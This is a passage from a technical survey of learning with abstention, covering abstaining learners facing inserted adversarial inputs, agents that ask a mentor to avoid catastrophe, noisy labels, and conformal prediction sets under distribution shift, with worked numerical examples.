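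Changing the shape of the tree trades mistakes against false abstentions. With b children per point and blocks of b inputs, an answer is wrong with probability about 1/b, and an abstention counts as false with probability b/T. A learner that always answers therefore makes about T/b mistakes, and one that always abstains makes b false abstentions. Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that when d = 1, for any a between 0 and 1, some adversary forces every learner to make either T^a/32 mistakes or T^(1−a)/2 false abstentions on average.

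Upper bounds took longer. In 2023, Goel and colleagues gave learners for two special cases, classes with d = 1 and rectangles, with errors that grow like √T up to logarithmic factors. Edelman and Goel added a learner for straight boundaries in the plane, at a rate of T^(2/3). Their result was encouraging because earlier work had shown that an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can defeat any learner for that class that is not allowed to abstain. Such an attacker inserts many inputs to spoil one prediction, and one spoiled prediction hardly matters here if the learner handles the inserted inputs well.

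Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension d. Their method runs many learners in parallel, each with a different guess about which past inputs came from P, and combines their answers. It makes at most about T^(3a) mistakes and d²T^(1−a) false abstentions. The sum of these bounds grows most slowly with T when a = 1/4, at a rate of T^(3/4).

### Counting the labels that could still change

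Blanchard and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap with a score that the learner computes from its history alone. A group of past examples adds β^(group size) to the score, where β is now small, if hiding the group's labels would leave every labelling of it consistent with the other examples. The empty group always counts, so the score is at least 1. The learner doesn't divide the score by the length of the history, so an adversary can't dilute it with copies. As before, the learner computes what the score would become under each possible label and abstains if both results are more than 3/4 of the current score.

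In the interval problem with β = 0.001, suppose every past label is 0. Any one of them could have been 1 instead, so the score grows with every input. A label of 1 on a new input would determine nearly all of those past labels. After about 340 inputs, such a label would bring the score below 3/4 of its current value, and the learner starts to answer 0 between past inputs.

Each new input raises the score by a factor of at most 1 + β, and each mistake lowers it to 3/4 or less. With β = 0.001, the growth from about 290 inputs offsets one mistake, so a million rounds allow at most about 3,500 mistakes. To bound false abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues show that any history contains at most about 2d/β examples on which the learner would have abstained if that example had come last. Every order of the draws from P is equally likely, so the chance that the latest of i draws is one of these examples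 is at most 2d/(βi). Summing this over the run gives a bound with an extra factor of log T, which they remove by giving more weight to older examples.

The result is of order T^a mistakes and dT^(1−a) false abstentions, for any a from 0 up to but not including 1. For d = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constant factors:

| a | Mistakes | False abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 100 | 100,000 |
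| 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The product of the two numbers is always dT. Using d copies of the tree problem side by side, Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The best balance is √(dT) mistakes and √(dT) false abstentions, or about 3,200 of each. A learner that knew P would need 480 mistakes and two false abstentions.

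The upper and lower bounds match in how fast the errors grow, but their constants are far apart. For a = 1/2, the simple version of the proof gives upper bounds of about 3,500 mistakes and 98,000 false abstentions. The lower bound on the total, √(dT)/1,024, is about 3.

Blanchard and colleagues also cover the case where the learner never sees the correct label after abstaining. If the learner stored only the labels it saw, its own decisions would bias its history. Their algorithm for this case instead stores every input without its label and uses labels only to rule out hypotheses after a mistake. Its bounds are nearly the same.

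### Adversaries who plan ahead and adversaries who react

The argument about the order of the draws works only if the inserted inputs stay the same when the draws swap places. It therefore requires an *oblivious* adversary, who fixes all the insertions in advance, like a spammer who writes a thousand messages and then sends them all. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each insertion after seeing the earlier draws and the learner's earlier decisions. A spammer is adaptive if he checks which messages got through before writing the next one, and real attackers can often check this.

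The guarantee for a known P also holds against adaptive adversaries. When P is unknown, the 2023 learners for d = 1 and for rectangles still work against them. For other classes, the results in Yu and Blanchard and in the later paper need an extra assumption that limits how many different consistent sets a small number of labelled examples can produce. The class of flat boundaries in p dimensions satisfies this assumption, and Blanchard and colleagues prove bounds for it of order T^a + p⁵(log T)⁵ on mistakes and p⁵T^(1−a)(log T)⁵ on false abstentions.

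As a function of T, this bound is almost as good as the one for the oblivious case. But for p = 2 and a million rounds, p⁵(ln T)⁵ is about 16 million, so the bound allows more mistakes than there are rounds. Yu and Blanchard ask whether any learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension against adaptive adversaries, and the later paper doesn't settle this question.

### Asking a mentor for help

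*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models the person who has to deal with the inputs on which a learner abstains. At each step, an agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor could be a doctor who supervises an AI doctor, or a driver who can take over from a robotic car. Every request counts toward the total, whether or not the input was unusual, and the agent gets feedback only from the mentor.

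The aim is also stricter. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities over the run. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues want the gap between the mentor's score and the agent's to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

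The agent needs a way to transfer what it learns from one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action for one input on another reduces safety by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. An action borrowed from a very similar input is then nearly as safe as the one the mentor would take.

Their first result is that, even with this assumption, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if the inputs are i.i.d. and the agent knows them all in advance. For example, let L = 1, and let a million inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1. Divide this range into 10,000 equal sections, and choose the safe action in each by a coin toss. The other action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which is greatest in the middle of the section and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks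 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe.

This construction needs a mentor whose behaviour can follow any pattern across the sections, so the class of possible mentors has infinite VC dimension. The positive result applies if the mentor's policy comes from a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are *smoothed*, meaning that the adversary picks only a distribution for each input and can't concentrate it too heavily on any small region.

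The agent in the positive result keeps a weight for each of a finite list of candidate policies and usually follows one drawn according to the weights. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen a different action, which keeps mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks before taking an action if the current input is too far from every past input for which the mentor gave that action.

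This works less well as the number of dimensions, n, grows. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the gap to the mentor shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one dimension and a million steps, the gap is 0.01 and the agent makes 100,000 requests. With ten dimensions, the gap is about 0.5 and the agent makes 720,000 requests, so it would ask on most steps and still be far less safe than its mentor.

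Plaut and colleagues show that when an adversary picks the exact inputs, the problem is also solvable for some classes with finite VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension. They leave open whether it is solvable for all such classes.

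## Noisy labels and a hypothesis class that omits the truth

Realizability assumes that the training labels are correct and that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Either assumption can fail without the other, and the learner is more likely to notice incorrect labels than a hypothesis class that omits the true rule.

One wrong label can remove the true rule from the consistent set, or leave the set empty. When labelling errors are random and the training set is large, the set is usually empty. For example, if the true cut-off is 0.6, 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, about ten labels will be wrong. A cut-off can still fit all the examples only if the wrong labels form an unbroken run next to 0.6, which almost never happens. When no cut-off fits, the unanimity rule abstains on every input, which is useless as a prediction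 but alerts the user that something is wrong.

A class that is too small may produce no warning. Khani and colleagues point out that "largest" means longest in "largest river" but biggest in "largest city". Suppose the class contains only mappings in which a word contributes the same symbols wherever it appears, and the training examples are:

| Phrase | Output |
| --- | --- |
| city | {city} |
| river | {river} |
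| largest city | {biggest, city} |

All three training outputs are correct, and exactly one mapping fits them. That mapping sends "largest" to the symbol biggest, so the unanimity rule outputs {biggest, river} for "largest river" when the correct output is {longest, river}. More examples of the same three phrases would not change this, and an adversary who sends only "largest river" makes the rule wrong every time. If that phrase had occurred in training, no mapping would have fitted the data and the failure would have been obvious.

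A larger class fixes this example. If the program treats each pair of neighbouring words as a unit, as in the GeoQuery experiment, "largest river" is a new unit and the program abstains. But a larger class can also prevent correct answers. If the training set also contained "lake" on its own, the smaller class would correctly output {biggest, lake} for "largest lake", while the program that uses pairs would abstain. The training data can't prove that a class is large enough, because for any input outside the training set, some rule outside the class may fit every example and give a different output.

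### A budget of altered labels

Suppose the hypothesis class contains the true mapping but some training labels may be wrong. Khani and colleagues assume that an adversary has added or deleted at most k output symbols across the whole training set. They keep every mapping in the class whose outputs differ from the recorded ones by at most k symbols in total. The true mapping is among those kept, so any answer on which all the kept mappings agree is still correct.

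If mappings contain only whole numbers, repeated examples can outweigh the adversary's changes. Suppose the word a appears alone in three training examples, each with one copy of t, and k = 1. A mapping in which a contributes 0 or 2 copies is off by one symbol on each example. That makes three in total, more than k allows, so only the true mapping remains. With a single such example, 0, 1 and 2 copies would all remain possible and the program would abstain.

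The program is guaranteed to answer an input if every mapping that gives that input a different output also changes more than 2k symbols in the correct training outputs. The threshold is 2k because the adversary can disguise k of those differences and the budget allows another k. The search is still an integer linear program, so the check with random weights from the earlier section works unchanged.

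The budget makes the version with fractions useless. In the same three examples, a could contribute any amount from 2/3 to 4/3, because an error of 1/3 on each example adds up to 1. With a thousand examples the range is 0.999 to 1.001, which is still not a single value. Unless the best-fitting mappings use up the whole budget, every word's contribution can vary slightly, so the mappings never agree exactly on any phrase.

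One workaround would be to compute the smallest and largest possible count of each symbol, and answer if each range contains only one whole number. Khani and colleagues do not discuss this variant, which would require solving two linear programs per symbol for every input.

One proposal is to clean the training set instead. The program leaves out one example at a time, applies the integer method with its budget to the rest, and drops the example if the remaining mappings disagree on its input. It should also compare the recorded output with the unanimous one, because an altered example can pass a test that uses only the input. The faster methods can then run on the cleaned data. Cleaning discards every example that the others do not confirm, so the training set needs a lot of repetition. In the running example, it would discard all three phrases, "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area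 of Iowa".

On artificial data, precision stayed at 100%, as the assumptions guaranteed, but coverage fell as the number of altered symbols grew. Rare words explain the fall. If k = 10, a word that occurs once in each of ten examples remains undetermined even when nobody has altered anything, because changing its contribution by one symbol changes at most 10 symbols in total. If the user sets k too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the user gets no warning.

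A budget can also hide that a class is too small. Suppose the training set contains many copies of the three phrases in the table and one correct example of "largest river". With k = 2, the program can treat that example as if someone had replaced biggest with longest, and the only remaining mapping is the wrong one. Without the budget, the consistent set would have been empty, and the user would have known that something was wrong.

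### Keeping every hypothesis close to the best

A method that Wiener and El-Yaniv published in 2011 doesn't need a limit on the number of wrong labels or a class that contains the true rule. It keeps every hypothesis whose training error is within some allowance of the lowest in the class, and answers only if all of them agree. Balsubramani gives the allowance as

4√(2(d ln(2en/d) + ln(8/δ))/n).

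If the examples are i.i.d., then with high probability every hypothesis has a training error within half this allowance of its true error. The best rule in the class may therefore have a training error up to half the allowance above its true error, and the hypothesis with the lowest training error may have one up to half the allowance below its true error. Since the best rule has the lowest true error, the two training errors differ by at most the full allowance, and the learner keeps the best rule.

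For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 training examples, the allowance is about 0.19, so a hypothesis whose training error is 19 percentage points higher than the best one's can still prevent an answer.

The effect on coverage can be severe. Suppose the hypotheses are flat boundaries through the centre of a 10-dimensional space, so that d = 10, the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, and every label is correct. The share of inputs on which two boundaries disagree is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so the learner keeps every boundary within about 34 degrees of the true one. At least one of these boundaries gives the wrong label for about 93% of inputs, so coverage is about 7% even without noise. Raising it to about 84% would take 10 million examples.

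Gelbhart and El-Yaniv use a tighter allowance that depends on the lowest training error. When that error is close to zero, the allowance shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the same 10-dimensional problem with 100,000 examples, the two formulas give:

| Allowance | Coverage with correct labels | Coverage with 5% of labels flipped at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiener and El-Yaniv: 0.19 in both cases | 7% | 4% |
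| Gelbhart and El-Yaniv: 0.019, or 0.052 with flips | 86% | 59% |

The learner can still check agreement by retraining with the opposite label forced on the input. It now abstains if this raises the training error by no more than the allowance. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv say that this constrained search is difficult but that heuristics can approximate it.

### Agreement with the best rule is not correctness

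This method has a weaker guarantee than the unanimity rule. Wherever the method answers, it gives the same output as the best rule in the class, but that output can be wrong. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv call a learner with this guarantee *pointwise-competitive*.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only those between 0.6 and 0.9 have label 1. The best cut-off is 0.6, which is wrong on the 10% of inputs above 0.9. With 100,000 examples, Balsubramani's formula for d = 1 gives an allowance of about 0.08, so the learner abstains between roughly 0.52 and 0.68 and answers 1 above 0.68. An adversary who sends only inputs above 0.9 gets a wrong answer every time. Abstention no longer prevents this attack, which also works on point estimates.

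If several rules tie for best, the learner can predict a label only where they all agree. Suppose only inputs between 0.6 and 0.8 have label 1. A cut-off at 0.6 is wrong on 20% of inputs, and so is a cut-off at 1, which labels nearly everything 0. The two rules disagree on every input from 0.6 up to 1, so the learner must abstain on 40% of inputs however much data it has. This is why the general bound on the abstention rate includes a term proportional to the error of the best rule, which doesn't shrink as n grows.

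The unanimity rule needed i.i.d. training data only for coverage, but the learner now needs it for reliable answers too. When no hypothesis is perfect, an adversary can select training inputs on which the best hypothesis errs often enough that the learner discards it.

### Random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones

Suppose the true rule is in the class and each training label is flipped with a probability that may vary by input but never exceeds some limit below 1/2. The true rule still has the lowest expected error. If 10% of labels are flipped everywhere, the true rule disagrees with 10% of the recorded labels, and a hypothesis that is wrong on 1% of inputs disagrees with 10.8%.

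Goldwasser and colleagues use this to clean the labels. They run ERM on a large noisy sample and use the resulting hypothesis to relabel n fresh training inputs. If the sample is large enough, all n new labels are correct with high probability. Rejectron or any other method that assumes realizability can then use them, and the test inputs can still be arbitrary.

Their bound on the sample size is of order dn²/(δ²(1 − 2η)²), where η is the upper limit on the probability that a label is flipped. For d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion noisy examples, ignoring a constant factor. The result proves that random noise can be removed in principle, but few people could apply it as stated.

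Systematic errors are worse because no amount of data removes them. Goldwasser and colleagues study a learner that knows only that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test distribution. They prove that, even for a class with d = 1, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on test inputs plus its abstention rate on training inputs will average less than √(η/8), which is about 3.5% for η = 1%.

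A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose ten kinds of message each make up 1% of the training inputs. One kind is always spam and the other nine never are, but annotators labelled every training message "not spam". For each kind, the class contains a rule that flags only that kind. The rule that flags the spam kind disagrees with just 1% of the training labels. The test inputs consist of the ten kinds in equal parts, with correct labels, and this rule makes no errors on them.

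The learner cannot tell which kind the annotators mislabeled. If it answers "not spam" to all ten, it errs on 10% of test inputs. If it abstains on all ten, it abstains on 10% of training inputs. If it abstains on only some of them, the two rates still add up to 10% on average, which is √η. Fewer kinds would increase the errors, and more kinds would increase the abstentions.

Rejectron can match the square root up to a constant factor if the user knows η. It then has to search over alternatives that contradict a few training labels, so it gives each training example much less weight. The constants are so large that if η is 1% for both distributions, the bounds allow errors on 30% of test inputs and abstentions on 57% of training inputs, even with unlimited data. At η = 0.01%, they allow about 3% and 6%.

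### Noisy labels when an adversary inserts inputs

In the sequential model where an adversary inserts inputs among ordinary draws from P, the learner can discard a hypothesis after a single contradictory label if labels are noise-free. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, studies the case where each label, including those of inserted inputs, is flipped with a fixed probability η below 1/2. Its result for noisy labels covers only cut-offs and requires the learner to know P.

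The learner abstains in the disputed gap and answers everywhere else. It waits until 16 ln T/(1 − 2η)² inputs have landed in the middle third of the gap, then discards every cut-off that did clearly worse on them than the best one. This is meant to remove at least a third of the gap each time. Because only inputs in the middle third count, an adversary can't trigger an update with inputs near the edge of the gap, which would rule out almost nothing.

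Heinzler bounds the expected number of mistakes over T rounds at one more than the true cut-off would make on the same noisy labels. The bound on false abstentions grows like (log T)². For a million rounds and η = 0.1, it allows about 28,000, while the unanimity rule makes at most about 28 when all labels are correct. Most of that increase comes from waiting for batches and from loose constants, since the bound is still about 19,000 for η = 0.

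One step of the proof seems to fail when the true cut-off splits a batch evenly. Cut-offs on both sides of the middle third then have an expected excess error equal to the removal threshold, so whether they are removed depends on chance. Halving the threshold and doubling the batch size would fix this and raise the bound to about 49,000.

The adversary in this model is also more restricted than before, because it cannot insert inputs from regions where P has zero probability. Heinzler expects extending the method to other classes to be much harder.

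### What ERM still guarantees

When training and test examples come from the same distribution, the point estimate needs none of these repairs. ERM still returns a hypothesis whose error is close to the lowest in the class, even if the labels are noisy or the class omits the truth. Heinzler quotes the standard result that coming within ε of the lowest error takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1%, this is about 130,000, ignoring constants. If the class contained a perfect rule, about 1,300 would be enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

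The reasoning behind Wiener and El-Yaniv's allowance also bounds how far ERM's error can exceed that of the best rule. With 100,000 examples and d = 10, this bound is again about 0.19. ERM usually does much better than this, and its predictions don't depend on the formula. But the selective learner uses the formula to decide when to abstain, so it loses coverage whenever the formula is too pessimistic.

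ERM's advantage is just as clear when compared with the square-root limit. If the best rule has an error of 1% and the distribution doesn't change, ERM answers every input with an error only slightly above 1%. In the spam example, it would label every message "not spam", which matches all the annotators' labels but is wrong on 10% of the test inputs, where the labels are correct.

### When the correct answers change

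All of these methods assume that training and test labels come from the same rule, or nearly the same one. In the cut-off problem, suppose the examples have narrowed the true cut-off to between 0.599 and 0.601, and the cut-off then moves to 0.8. The correct label for 0.7 is now 0, but ERM and every hypothesis in the consistent set predict 1. Neither approach has a guarantee here, and more of the old training data would only narrow the disputed gap around the old cut-off.

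The result about η can cover small changes. If the cut-off moves from 0.6 to 0.61 and the test inputs stay evenly spread, the old rule is wrong on only 1% of them. But if an adversary sends only inputs between 0.6 and 0.61, the old rule is wrong on all of them. Unlabelled test inputs may not help the learner detect the change, because their distribution can be exactly the same as before. In that case, the learner needs labels from after the change.

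## Prediction sets built from calibration data

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, outputs a set of labels for each input and guarantees how often that set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even if the hypothesis class omits the true rule, but it requires test examples to come from the same source as the calibration examples.

### The split method

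The version in most common use splits the labelled data in two:

1. Train a point estimate on the first part and leave it fixed from then on.
2. Choose a *score* that measures how badly a label fits an input. If the point estimate gives each label a probability, a common score is 1 minus that probability.
3. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n examples in the second part, the *calibration set*.
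4. Let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores.
5. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the point estimate gives "cat" 0.55, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.15, the set is {cat, dog}.

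The proof requires the calibration examples and the test example to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order is equally likely. I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable. Since the point estimate is fixed, the 99 calibration scores and the score of the test input's true label are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the test score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label exactly when the test score is at most the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when the test score's rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100, or 1 − α. For other values of n, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up, and ties can only raise it. With fewer than nine calibration examples, k would be larger than n, so the method must output every label.

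The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over inputs. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often individual calibration sets reached 90% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each of 1,000 trials used 1,000 random images for calibration and the other 49,000 for testing. Containment averaged 90.1%, and the prediction sets averaged 1.8 labels. But only 55% of the calibration sets gave a containment of at least 90%. A slightly higher threshold raised that share to 90% and the average size of the prediction sets to 2.0 labels.

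Another test used MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, and a language model that answers 71.7% of them correctly. The conformal sets contained the right answer 90.1% of the time and had 1.76 options on average.

### How conformal sets differ from consistent sets

Suppose the true cut-off is 0.6, the point estimate is 0.45, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let the score of a label be 0 if the point estimate agrees with it, and otherwise the distance from the input to 0.45. The true label has a score of 0 on 85% of inputs. On the inputs between 0.45 and 0.6, its score ranges from 0 to 0.15. With α = 0.1 and a large calibration set, the threshold is 0.05, which gives these sets:

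| Input | True label | Conformal set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.4 | 0 | {0} |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | {0, 1} |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | {1} |
| Above 0.6 | 1 | {1} |

The conformal sets contain the true label 90% of the time, as guaranteed, and all the failures are at inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. The earlier training examples, at 0.2 and 0.7, are consistent with cut-offs anywhere between them, so both labels are possible throughout that range. The conformal sets are much smaller because they leave out any label that scores above the threshold, even if the examples allow it. A set with one label therefore doesn't show that the other label is impossible.

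Many calibration inputs above 0.45 have label 0, so a cut-off of 0.45 is too low. A learner that assumed its hypothesis class was correct would use the calibration labels to narrow down the cut-off. Conformal prediction uses them only to set the threshold, so it also works when the class is wrong. In the earlier example where only inputs between 0.6 and 0.9 have label 1, the method that keeps every cut-off close to the best one was wrong on all inputs above 0.9. With a point estimate of 0.6 and α = 0.05, conformal sets contain the true label for 95% of inputs, but they contain both labels for 70%.

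| | Conformal set | Labels the consistent set allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the class contain the true rule? | No | Yes |
| Can labels be noisy? | Yes, if calibration and test labels are equally noisy | No, unless the method allows for altered labels |
| Must test inputs come from the same source? | Yes | No |
| How often is the true label in the set? | At least 1 − α of the time, on average | Always, for every input |

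Without further assumptions, conformal prediction cannot match the unanimity rule's guarantee for each input. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs of this for numerical outputs. If a method's intervals were guaranteed to contain the true output with probability 1 − α at almost every input, for every possible distribution, they would have infinite average length at any input that has probability zero on its own. The unanimity rule can give a guarantee for each input because the hypothesis class limits what the true rule can be.

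### Small sets that miss the true label

In the cut-off example, an adversary could choose to send only inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. Every set is then {1} and every true label is 0, so containment is zero. The sets are as small as those for the easiest inputs, so the user cannot tell from their size that they are wrong. The unanimity rule, with its two training examples, would abstain on all of these inputs.

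Ordinary shifts can have a similar effect. Long and colleagues calibrated on clean ImageNet images and tested on corrupted ones. With random noise, the share of prediction sets containing the true label fell from 87% at the mildest of five levels to 50% at the strongest. With mild motion blur, the share was 87.4%, and the median set had only 1.8 labels.

They also predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming each would keep its speed and direction. The prediction set is a circle around the predicted position. When calibrated on vehicles that drove straight, the circle had a radius of 20.3 metres and contained the true position only 66.9% of the time for vehicles that turned. The radius is the same for every vehicle, so it cannot show that a turning vehicle is harder to predict. The prediction errors, by contrast, barely changed from Boston to Singapore.

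### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee under covariate shift if the learner knows the ratio Q(x)/P(x), the same weight that importance weighting uses. Each calibration score counts in proportion to the weight of its input. The method assigns the test input's weight to a score of infinity, because the true score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score for which the scores at or below it carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight.

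Suppose a calibration set has 90 photographs and 9 cartoons, and every cartoon has a higher score than every photograph. Without weights, the threshold for α = 0.1 is the highest photograph score, so the sets miss the true label of every cartoon. If half the test images are cartoons, containment is about 50%. With the weights from the earlier example, 5/9 for a photograph and 5 for a cartoon, the calibration photographs have a total weight of 50 and the calibration cartoons 45. A test cartoon adds 5, which brings the total to 100. The photographs and the eight lowest-scoring cartoons have a combined weight of 90, so the threshold rises to the eighth-lowest cartoon score. A new cartoon scores at or below this threshold with probability 8/10, and a new photograph always scores below it, so containment is 90%.

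In the earlier case, where a set of 1,000 images contains about one cartoon, a test cartoon would carry a third of the total weight. No finite score threshold can then cover 90% of the total weight, so the prediction set includes every label, which amounts to abstaining.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. They created a shift by drawing test inputs unevenly and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data:

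| Test inputs and method | Average containment |
| --- | --- |
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Weighting made containment vary more from split to split, because a calibration set with unequal weights behaves like a smaller one. A common formula for the effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about 36 for the 90 photographs and 9 cartoons.

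Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell training inputs from unlabelled test inputs and using its odds as the ratio. One classifier sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of coming from the test set, which would have made the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 99%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also applies weighting to *label shift*, in which the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs with each label stays the same.

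Weighting doesn't protect against an adversary who reacts to the learner. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard covariate shift requires a test distribution that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the training data. An adversary who picks inputs after inspecting the point estimate violates this condition. The paper also discusses weighting for test distributions that depend on the training data, where the weights must reflect that dependence.

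### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about where inputs come from, but the learner must see the correct label after each prediction. It replaces the fixed α with a running value α_t, which it updates after every input:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005.

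If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every label, so the next prediction cannot miss and α_t rises again. As a result, α_t never falls below −γ. Each miss lowers α_t by a fixed amount, so this floor limits the number of misses. If α_t starts at 0.1, a run of T inputs has at most 0.1T + 21 misses, however the inputs are chosen. Gibbs and Candès also prove a lower bound on the number of misses, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10%.

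An adversary can still make the output nearly useless. Suppose they can always find an input whose true label scores above any finite threshold. After 23 misses in a row, α_t is below 0 and the learner outputs every label. From then on, each miss leads to about nine more sets with every label. The miss rate tends to the guaranteed 10%, but about 90% of the sets contain every label, so they give the user no information. A learner could meet the same long-run guarantee while ignoring the inputs, by outputting every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time.

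The method is more useful when the world changes for other reasons. It can adapt even when the correct answers change, because it keeps receiving new labels. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. A fixed α failed clearly on some of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12, and on the four stocks they plotted, its containment over two-year windows stayed within random variation of 90%.

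### Allowing for a limited shift

If the learner has no test labels, it can instead assume a limit on the shift. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that containment is at least 1 − α − ρ if the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions is at most ρ. To guarantee 90% containment when ρ = 0.02, the learner can aim for 92% on the calibration distribution. But if ρ is 0.1 or more, the target would be at least 100%, so the learner can guarantee 90% only by outputting every label.

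*C-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar bound for a language model calibrated to a target of 88% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Containment stayed well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions. The bound must hold even if an adversary picks the worst inputs, and nobody chose the GPQA questions to make this threshold fail.

In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) allow every example to move a small distance, as when an adversary alters a few pixels, and a share ρ of the examples to change in any way. They show that the scores then undergo the same kind of shift. If the small movements change each score by at most η, the learner aims for a containment of about 1 − α + ρ and adds η to the threshold.

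Long and colleagues tested this correction, and a stricter version of their own that aims for 90% containment on at least 90% of calibration sets:

| Correction | Containment, blurred images | Labels in median set | Containment, turning vehicles | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.4% | 1.8 | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| Aolaritei and colleagues | 90.7% | 2.5 | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
| Long and colleagues | 96.0% | 6.8 | 96.9% | 36.7 m |

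These results do not show that a user could have chosen the right limits in advance. For the images, Long and colleagues set the limits ρ and η so that the method of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% at the mildest corruption level. With the same limits, every method got worse as the corruption increased. Long and colleagues describe how to estimate the limits from data as an open problem.

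Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on unlabelled test inputs, using labels that the classifier assigns. They assume a limit on how much the inputs with each label can shift. In its simplest form, this method can hide the classifier's errors. On inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, a point estimate of 0.45 would assign label 1 every time, and these labels would always match its predictions, so the threshold would fall to 0. Siahkali and colleagues therefore make the assigned labels partly random where the classifier is uncertain. On three standard image collections, this reduced the loss of containment but made the sets larger. It would not help in the cut-off example, because the point estimate there comes with no measure of uncertainty.

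### Sets that work across several sources

Sometimes the training data come from several sources, or *domains*, such as different patients. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) look for prediction sets that also work on new domains. They want each label to be in the set in at least 90% of the cases where it is the true label, in as many domains as possible. They assume that training and test domains are drawn independently from one distribution over domains, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to whole domains.

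Even this assumption is not enough for simple hypothesis classes. Tsibulsky and colleagues define a VC dimension that counts domains instead of inputs, and prove that it is infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features. It becomes finite if the inputs with each label follow Gaussian distributions that have the same shape in every domain but may differ in centre and overall spread. With two labels and ten features, meeting the target in about 5,500 training domains, ignoring a constant factor, then guarantees with 95% confidence that at most 10% of new domains miss it.

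They compare two practical methods. *Robust conformal* calibrates a separate threshold for each label in each training domain, and includes a label if it passes the threshold of any domain. *SET-COVER* trains a neural network to output small sets while meeting the 90% target in every training domain. The table shows results on new domains, which are patients for the tumour scans and combinations of region and year for the satellite images:

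| Method | Tumour scans: domains that meet the target | Median set size | Satellite images: domains that meet the target | Median set size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single label (ERM) | 63% | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 |
| Robust conformal | 93% | 1.79 | 43% | 1.17 |
| SET-COVER | 71% | 1.05 | 72% | 1.10 |

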